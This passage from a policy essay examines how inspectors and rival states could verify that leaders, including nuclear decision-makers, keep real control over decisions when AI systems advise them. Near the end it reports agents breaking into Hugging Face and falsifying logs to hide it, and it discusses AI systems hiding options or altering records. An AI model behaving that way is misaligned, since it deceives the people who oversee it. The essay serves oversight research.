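4. He tells her that the decision is hers alone, and asks whether she wants to go ahead or would like him to negotiate.
5. If she agrees, he confirms to the bank in writing that he has given this advice.

An inspector could interview the leader without her phone or laptop, and with nobody who runs the adviser system present. He would need facts from sources other than the system. He might choose some of her recent decisions at random and ask which options she rejected, where her main facts came from, what would happen if she were wrong and what would have changed her mind. He would then change one of the facts. If she had ordered a blockade, for example, he could ask what she would do if the same port supplied an ally with medicine. A leader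 who had thought the decision through could work out what the change implied, but one who had memorised a summary might only repeat it.

The interviewer could use a rule of evidence from the same judgment to choose other decisions to ask about. If a wife shows that she trusted her husband with her finances, and the transaction calls for an explanation, the court will normally infer undue influence unless he can offer a satisfactory one. The worse the transaction was for her, the better his explanation must be. If a leader trusts her AI system and suddenly abandons a promise she had campaigned on for years, that decision also calls for an explanation.

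The interviewer shouldn't treat a bad decision as proof of subordination, because a leader can make foolish decisions that are entirely her own. The House of Lords similarly held that a solicitor may advise a wife against an unwise transaction but normally can't veto it, because a competent adult may make her own mistakes.

An interview would expose a leader who doesn't know what she signed, as the Australian trial exposed Peter Borgas, but it is much less likely to expose one who understands the policy and took all her reasons from the system. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, said that someone can fully understand a transaction "and yet still be acting under the undue influence of another". The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that the client was free of improper influence, but the House of Lords rejected this because solicitors lacked the means to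 find out and the inquiry would be "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive". Lord Bingham thought the new steps would virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

Privacy also helps a leader less than it helps a frightened wife, because the leader may have no hidden objection to reveal. A duress code would help a leader less for the same reason.

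The leader can also rehearse the likely questions with her staff or the AI system, which would make it hard for the interviewer to tell good preparation from good judgement. Unfamiliar questions help, but she may still read her papers more carefully before an interview. Preparation isn't necessarily dishonest, and a leader who learns enough to answer any question has become better informed. But good answers in the interview don't show that she understood the decision when she made it.

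The Law Society's *Undue influence*, a guide for solicitors, expects proper advice to take several chargeable hours, with a full note of the meeting and a letter to the client. Interviewing a leader about one major decision might take half a day, so an inspector could cover only a few such decisions each year. The House of Lords let a husband's solicitor also advise his wife if there was no conflict of interest, mainly because a separate solicitor would cost more. That saving would be trivial for a head of government. The company that supplies the AI system should have no part in choosing the interviewer.

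### An exercise without the usual AI

A leader may explain her decisions well and still be unable to make one without AI. To test this, the inspector takes the AI away from her and her staff for several days and gives them an invented problem, such as a bank failure, for which the AI hasn't already written a plan. They have to gather the facts, think of the options and choose one. A panel then grades their plan and one the same staff produced with AI for a comparable problem, without knowing which is which.

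The plan made without AI will probably be slower and somewhat worse. The inspector needs to know whether it is good enough to act on and ready before the deadline.

Of the six methods, this one gives the clearest evidence of lost skills. It would quickly distinguish the prime minister who kept her own advisers from the one who let them go. But it tests what a leader can do, and she may not use that ability when the system is available. She could plan well on her own for three days and go back to approving everything on the fourth. The staff will also remember last month's AI briefings, so the inspector should include new facts they have to find for themselves.

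If 20 ministers and 60 officials took part for three days, the exercise would use 240 working days, not counting preparation. Rivals might also learn when the government was working without its usual tools. Holding the exercise on irregular dates would reduce that risk.

### A second source of information and options

A government can protect a leader from an AI system that leaves out options or reports by maintaining a second team to give her information and options. The team would have its own budget, its own data and direct access to her. For each decision under inspection, the AI system and the team would list the options separately. The inspector would compare the lists and ask why any serious option was missing from either.

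The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many options neither source found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. Suppose the system lists six options and the team lists five, with three on both lists. The team found three of the system's six, which suggests that it finds about half of all options. Since it listed five, there are probably about ten in total. The two lists together contain eight, so about two options may be missing from both.

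The estimate is crude because the lists are so short, and it assumes that the sources work independently and that all the options are equally easy to find. If the team used a model trained on much the same text as the system, the lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low. The inspector should therefore trace each source's information back to the original satellites, surveys and embassies.

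Article 14 contains a limited version of this safeguard. When software identifies someone from a face or other physical feature, the organisation using it may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Papers from a second team would help expose an AI system that hides options or reports, unless they left out the same things. They would not help if the leader didn't read them. To see whether she used them, the inspector could randomly vary which source she read first and check whether her choices changed with the order. If they did, the order was influencing her decisions.

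This is the most expensive method because it needs permanent staff. It also causes delay and lets more people into every secret, so a president planning a raid would probably resist it. Unlike the other methods, it directly gives her what she needs to stay in control, which is a basis for her decisions that did not come from the system.

### Combining the results into one argument

No single method covers every way in which a leader could lose control, but together they can support the claim that she is in control of a particular class of decisions:

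1. The inspector has named the decisions, the AI systems and the period, and the records omit no important consultation.
2. When she gave up her prior judgement, she did so for reasons that she or her staff could confirm without the system, as her notes and interviews show.
3. She rejected most seeded flaws and accepted most sound recommendations.
4. The exercise showed that she and her staff could make these decisions without the system in the time available.
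5. She regularly receives and uses facts and options from an independent source.
6. The standards by which she judges them did not come mainly from the system, as her old speeches and yearly answers indicate.
7. She handles the decisions that nobody tested in the same way as those that the inspector tested. This is the weakest premise.
8. Therefore, the systems do not regularly settle these decisions, and she has the practical ability to decide otherwise on grounds they did not supply.

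The seventh premise is the weakest because the inspector's evidence for it comes from decisions that somebody tested. The most important decisions are the hardest to test, and the leader may behave differently when she thinks nobody is watching.

Suppose an inspector is 95% sure of each of the first six premises but only 60% sure of the seventh, that untested decisions resemble tested ones. If the premises are independent, the chance that all seven are true is about 44%. Raising the inspector's confidence in each of the first six to 99% would increase that chance to 56%. Raising confidence in the seventh alone to 80% would increase it to 59%. An inspector with limited money should therefore spend more of it on tests that resemble the real decisions and less on perfecting the records.

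Failing one test does not establish that a leader is under an AI system's direction. A leader who approves many recommendations with planted flaws but governs well in an exercise without the system may be careless and still able to take back control. The case for subordination is much stronger if she also can't govern without the system.

An inspector can test enough visa or contract cases to make the seventh premise credible. For a war, the inspector could at most certify that the leader has the time, staff and independent information to refuse a recommendation to attack. That would be useful, but it would not show that she would refuse a bad recommendation.

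## Verifying human control between rival states

A president who invites an inspector can open her records to him and let him plant flawed recommendations among her papers. A rival government gets no such access, although its survival may depend on whether she makes her own decisions. Nuclear weapons are the best case to study because all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, have publicly endorsed some form of human control over these weapons.

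### What the nuclear powers have promised

In a nuclear launch, sensors detect something, people or software interpret it, somebody draws up options, the leader decides, and a chain of command carries out the order. States' promises of human control differ in which of these stages they cover, as the wording collected in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows.

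In a joint paper submitted to an NPT conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments a leader relies on. In November 2024 Joe Biden, then US president, and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the decision, not the stages before it.

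In its report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Biden administration had promised this for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The 2022 wording seems to require a human at every critical step, while one officer who reads the software's final summary could satisfy the 2026 wording. Neither version identifies the critical steps. The change may only have been meant to shorten the text.

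According to an unofficial translation, Russia told the same conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". The "field of nuclear weapons" could include early warning, but a president's final choice might be enough to count as a "decisive role". In 2024, Russia had opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

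| Commitment | Information behind the decision | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Covered, if "critical" | Assumed to be human | Covered, if "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| US report, 2026 | Covered | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |
| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | Probably covered | Unclear |

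The Arms Control Association reviewed these commitments in July 2026 and found no agreed definitions or guidelines on the use of AI in nuclear operations. It also found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about how to put the principle into practice and enforce it. The Pentagon has had a definition of "in the loop" since 2012, but it applies to weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. It doesn't cover what a human must do when software interprets radar data.

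Rival states may use the same term for different parts of a nuclear command system. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that "nuclear command, control and communications" refers in China mainly to the software and applications of command systems, while in the United States it also covers the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning and making decisions. If both governments promised to keep it under human control, their promises would therefore cover different things.

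The use of AI is spreading. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it interpret vast data streams. This use is compatible with the promise the United States made two months later, as long as a human is somewhere in the process.

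### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed human involvement in military AI decisions in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

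Bessent's statement covers far more than nuclear weapons but requires very little. Taken literally, it means that the AI system makes the decision and a human is somehow involved. His exact words may not matter much because he was speaking in an interview, but he also said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The capture of Maduro would have met that standard no matter how much Trump relied on Grok.

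The Chinese account is different again. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted words express a shared aim and don't mention military decisions. A verifier would have to establish what the two sides had agreed before checking whether either had kept the agreement.

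Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that day. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

The most relevant talks are the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the two governments agreed in September to set up. The White House said then that the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times'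 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session. An exchange of practices would go further than anything the Arms Control Association found in July, but each government would still have to trust the other's description of its practices.

### Lin's argument that limits on AI are unverifiable

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that states can't rely on agreements to limit AI in their nuclear forces. His reasoning runs as follows:

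1. Past nuclear treaties limited things that a rival could generally see. Satellites could watch a country build submarines and missile silos, and other states could observe its missile tests.
2. Work on AI is mainly civilian and happens behind closed doors, where satellites can't see it.
3. Inspectors inside the building could not tell what a computer was doing without viewing the code running on it.
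4. A determined government could disguise the purpose of that code fairly easily.
5. Therefore, nobody could verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command.
6. A state that signed one would also give up capabilities that might be very useful.
7. Therefore, states should not rely on such agreements to reduce threats to nuclear stability.

Past arms treaties also had to verify some hidden facts. Satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, so under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The hosts were allowed to cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. This method can't verify human control, because counting objects doesn't show how much a president relies on software.

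The difficulty with code is worse than the third premise suggests. Lin explains elsewhere in the article that a modern AI system's behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that humans generally can't interpret. Inspectors could have every line of code and still not know how the system would respond to an unusual radar signal. They could test it, but the host could install a different version after they left. This might take minutes, whereas building a secret missile silo takes years.

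Inspectors would also have many systems to check. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications. Suppose a state has 100 such systems, one of which secretly turns raw warnings into recommendations. Inspectors who may choose ten at random have a 10% chance of including that one. If they would fail to recognize what it does half the time, their chance of finding it falls to 5%, although that one system might supply everything the leader knows about an attack.

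Lin's fifth premise follows if verification means high confidence that a forbidden system is absent. The last step is less secure, because states sometimes benefit from agreements they can't fully check, especially when cheating would gain them little. Lin was discussing AI that could help a state destroy its rival's nuclear forces, for instance by locating submarines. A state that secretly kept such a system would gain a military advantage, so its rivals would have good reason to expect cheating.

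### Whether the argument applies to human judgement

Cheating on a promise of human control is less attractive because a government that lets a faulty AI system direct its leader endangers itself first. Lin argues that states can reduce the risks of their own AI through self-restraint, whatever their rivals do. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep this promise even if neither can check the other.

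Governments have less reason to keep the promise when speed matters. If each fears that the other will launch within minutes, it may hand more of the work to software to save time. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind could push states towards more automation, or towards launching as soon as they detect an attack. The promise could then fail even though both governments would have preferred to keep it.

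A promise of human judgement would also require different proof. A state would have to open every computer to show that it had no forbidden AI, but it can show that trained officers examine warnings by letting a rival meet the officers. They work in physical places, in shifts and under written procedures, so Lin's second premise doesn't fully apply to them. But a state could show a rival well-trained officers whose advice the president never hears, just as a company can show a tax court a board that makes no decisions.

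The most serious difficulty is that a president who takes all her reasons from AI may not know it, whereas a government that hides a missile is knowingly deceiving its rivals. Many of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment did not notice how much the agent had influenced them. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that nuclear decision-makers may be unaware that AI is shaping their understanding of events. The AI may be part of an ordinary surveillance system, or a junior analyst may have used a chatbot to draft a paragraph that ended up in a nuclear briefing.

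A state could therefore sincerely certify that it had kept its promise when it had not. It would have to investigate itself before it could certify compliance with any confidence. Shanahan proposes that US officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A rival couldn't check that every official complied, but a government without such a rule has little basis for assuring others that it has kept its promise.

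### What a rival could observe or be shown

Rivals can learn more about how long a leader has to decide than about other signs of her control, because that time depends partly on weapons they can see. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If it takes eight minutes to detect and confirm the attack and seven to send the order and launch from silos, she has at most 15 minutes to decide before she risks losing the silos. If she relies on submarines that the attack can't destroy, she can wait to see whether anything explodes. A rival can therefore estimate her decision time by counting silos and submarines and studying the state's public doctrine. A short time is good evidence that she can't realistically refuse an AI system's recommendation, but a long time is weaker evidence that she can, because she may spend it reading a single system's output.

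Staffing is harder to observe from outside. Intelligence agencies may learn how many people work at a warning centre, but not whether those people question the software or only keep it running. A state could reveal more by letting foreign officers see its training, or by explaining who is authorised to telephone a radar station and how often they practise.

An exercise would be even more informative. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A state could stage a similar alarm before foreign observers, who would watch whether the staff looked for evidence outside the system and whether their doubts reached whoever was playing the president. The observers would learn that the staff could do both, but not whether they had rehearsed for weeks or whether the real president would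 listen.

Governments have strong reasons to refuse such demonstrations. An enemy who knew which sensors the officers trusted, and how long a check took, would know what to fake and when to attack. Deterrence also depends on a rival believing that an attack would bring retaliation. If observers saw a president repeatedly dismiss alarms, the rival might conclude that she would also hesitate during a real attack. If she never doubted an alarm, the rival would fear that she might retaliate against a false one, so her government might prefer to leave the rival uncertain. Records of her actual deliberations would be the most useful evidence, but no government is likely to hand them over because they would show what she fears and what she would concede.

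Leaders can also question each other directly. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of 2026, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Over several meetings, each can see whether the other remembers what he promised, can defend it without notes and can respond to a fact that his briefers didn't anticipate. Such conversations could expose a leader who doesn't understand his own policy, but would be much less useful for detecting one who understands it well and learnt all of it from an AI system.

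Direct contact may be more useful in a crisis, because it gives a leader information that didn't pass through her own warning system. In the earlier example of a system with rare false alarms, the chance that an attack was real was one in eleven. If she telephones the accused leader and he denies attacking, she learns little, since an attacker would deny it too. But if he does something that an innocent leader could always do and an attacker could do only a tenth of the time, such as meeting her ambassador in an unprotected building, the chance of a real attack falls to about one in a hundred. She would then have a reason of her own to wait, even though she had verified nothing about how he makes decisions.

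### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and exchanges of information, make misunderstandings less likely but don't prove that anyone has kept a promise. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants nuclear states to regularly tell a standing group of experts how they use AI in nuclear command and what they do about the risks. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging nuclear states to publish policies that put human control into practice.

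Kimball also proposes "firebreaks", barriers that stop an automated process from leading to nuclear use without human approval. One would physically disconnect AI early-warning software from launch authority. An inspector can confirm a missing connection more easily than a program's purpose, though the host could restore the connection later. This firebreak would prevent an accidental launch, but it wouldn't prevent subordination if a person relays the software's recommendations and the president always accepts them. Kimball's proposal to keep AI out of target selection is more relevant to subordination because it would stop software from drawing up the options, but it would be much harder to verify.

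The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September could become the first working measure between them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command.

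These measures can help even when neither side can check them. Shanahan argues that the perception alone that a state is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising, so a credible explanation is useful in itself. To describe its procedures to a rival, a government must first establish what they are. An officer who objects that the software has too large a role can also cite a public promise.

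False assurance is a danger, however. Suppose Chinese planners believe that American nuclear alerts always reflect a president's considered judgement. If a faulty warning system prompts an alert and the president approves it without independent information, the planners will mistake a software error for a deliberate threat. Planners who distrusted the promise of human control might at least consider a malfunction. Vague promises make false assurance more likely, because each side can assume that the other has promised more than it has. Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen agreement already allow such assumptions.

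A weak promise might also reduce the pressure for a better one. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries' current relationship can support, though he adds that dialogue could help build confidence. If he is right, rejecting a weak promise would make nobody safer, because the likely alternative is no promise at all.

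The case for these measures is stronger than the case against them, as long as neither side gives up a safeguard because of them. A hotline does no harm if both governments keep their own warning officers and keep asking whether an alarming move by the other might be a mistake, but it could do a great deal of harm if either government decided it no longer needed to ask.

### When the inspecting state relies on AI

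If the United States and China did agree to exchange staff lists, procedures and recordings of exercises, analysts would face thousands of hours of video and documents in another language. They would probably use AI to translate and summarise them. Shanahan counts better tools for monitoring arms control among AI's potential benefits. But the American president might then learn from an AI system that her Chinese counterpart was not under the direction of AI systems. If she couldn't question that conclusion, she would be in the same position as the leader at the end of Lin's automated warning chain.

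A host government could unknowingly hand over records that its own software had altered. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs.

One possible safeguard is for inspectors to use AI systems from different makers. Suppose each system misses 10% of the cases in which a leader is under AI direction. If two systems err independently, both miss only 1% of cases. But different companies train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the output of other companies' models. Suppose that in 5% of cases, a shared blind spot makes every system fail, and that the remaining mistakes are independent. Two systems together then miss about 5.3% of cases and three miss about 5.0%, and adding more systems cannot bring the rate below 5%.

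Extra systems also produce more false accusations if the inspectors act whenever any one of them raises the alarm. If each system wrongly flags an independent leader 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, two systems produce a false accusation 19% of the time and three 27%. Requiring all the systems to agree would reduce false accusations but miss more of the real cases. Using systems from different makers does not rule out tampering either. A company that rigged its own system could cause an accusation if one alarm is enough, or block one if all the systems must agree. But its system's results would usually differ from the others', which would give the inspectors a reason to examine the original evidence.

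Human inspectors can notice things that are missing from the data. They could ask an officer to show them which telephone he would use, and see whether his colleagues looked confused when he reached for it. Inspectors from a neutral country would also have less reason to favour either side, though states that refuse access to a rival may refuse it to them as well. Neutral inspectors could still depend on AI. If they asked a chatbot to summarise the files, or accepted a list of suspicious cases that software had chosen, they would miss whatever the software left out.

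The inspecting state could reduce this dependence by giving its human inspectors a random sample of the original records and having them write down their conclusions before they see the software's. If the two disagreed, someone could check the original record. The sample would have to be large, because inspectors who read 100 records would have a 37% chance of missing a problem that appears in one record in a hundred. They would still miss problems that no human could recognise, however many records they read.

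Human inspectors and varied AI systems together would therefore do better than either alone, but they would not fully solve the problem. They would be most reliable on facts that a person can check without AI, such as whether staff at a radar station answer the telephone, and least reliable on whether a foreign president's reasons are her own, because the inspectors would have little to compare the software's answer with. The state under inspection also has an interest in how its rival reaches a conclusion, because a false accusation could make the rival more willing to strike first. Each government might therefore insist that named people on the other side review the original evidence before their leader acts on an accusation, but it would have to take the other government's word that they had done so.
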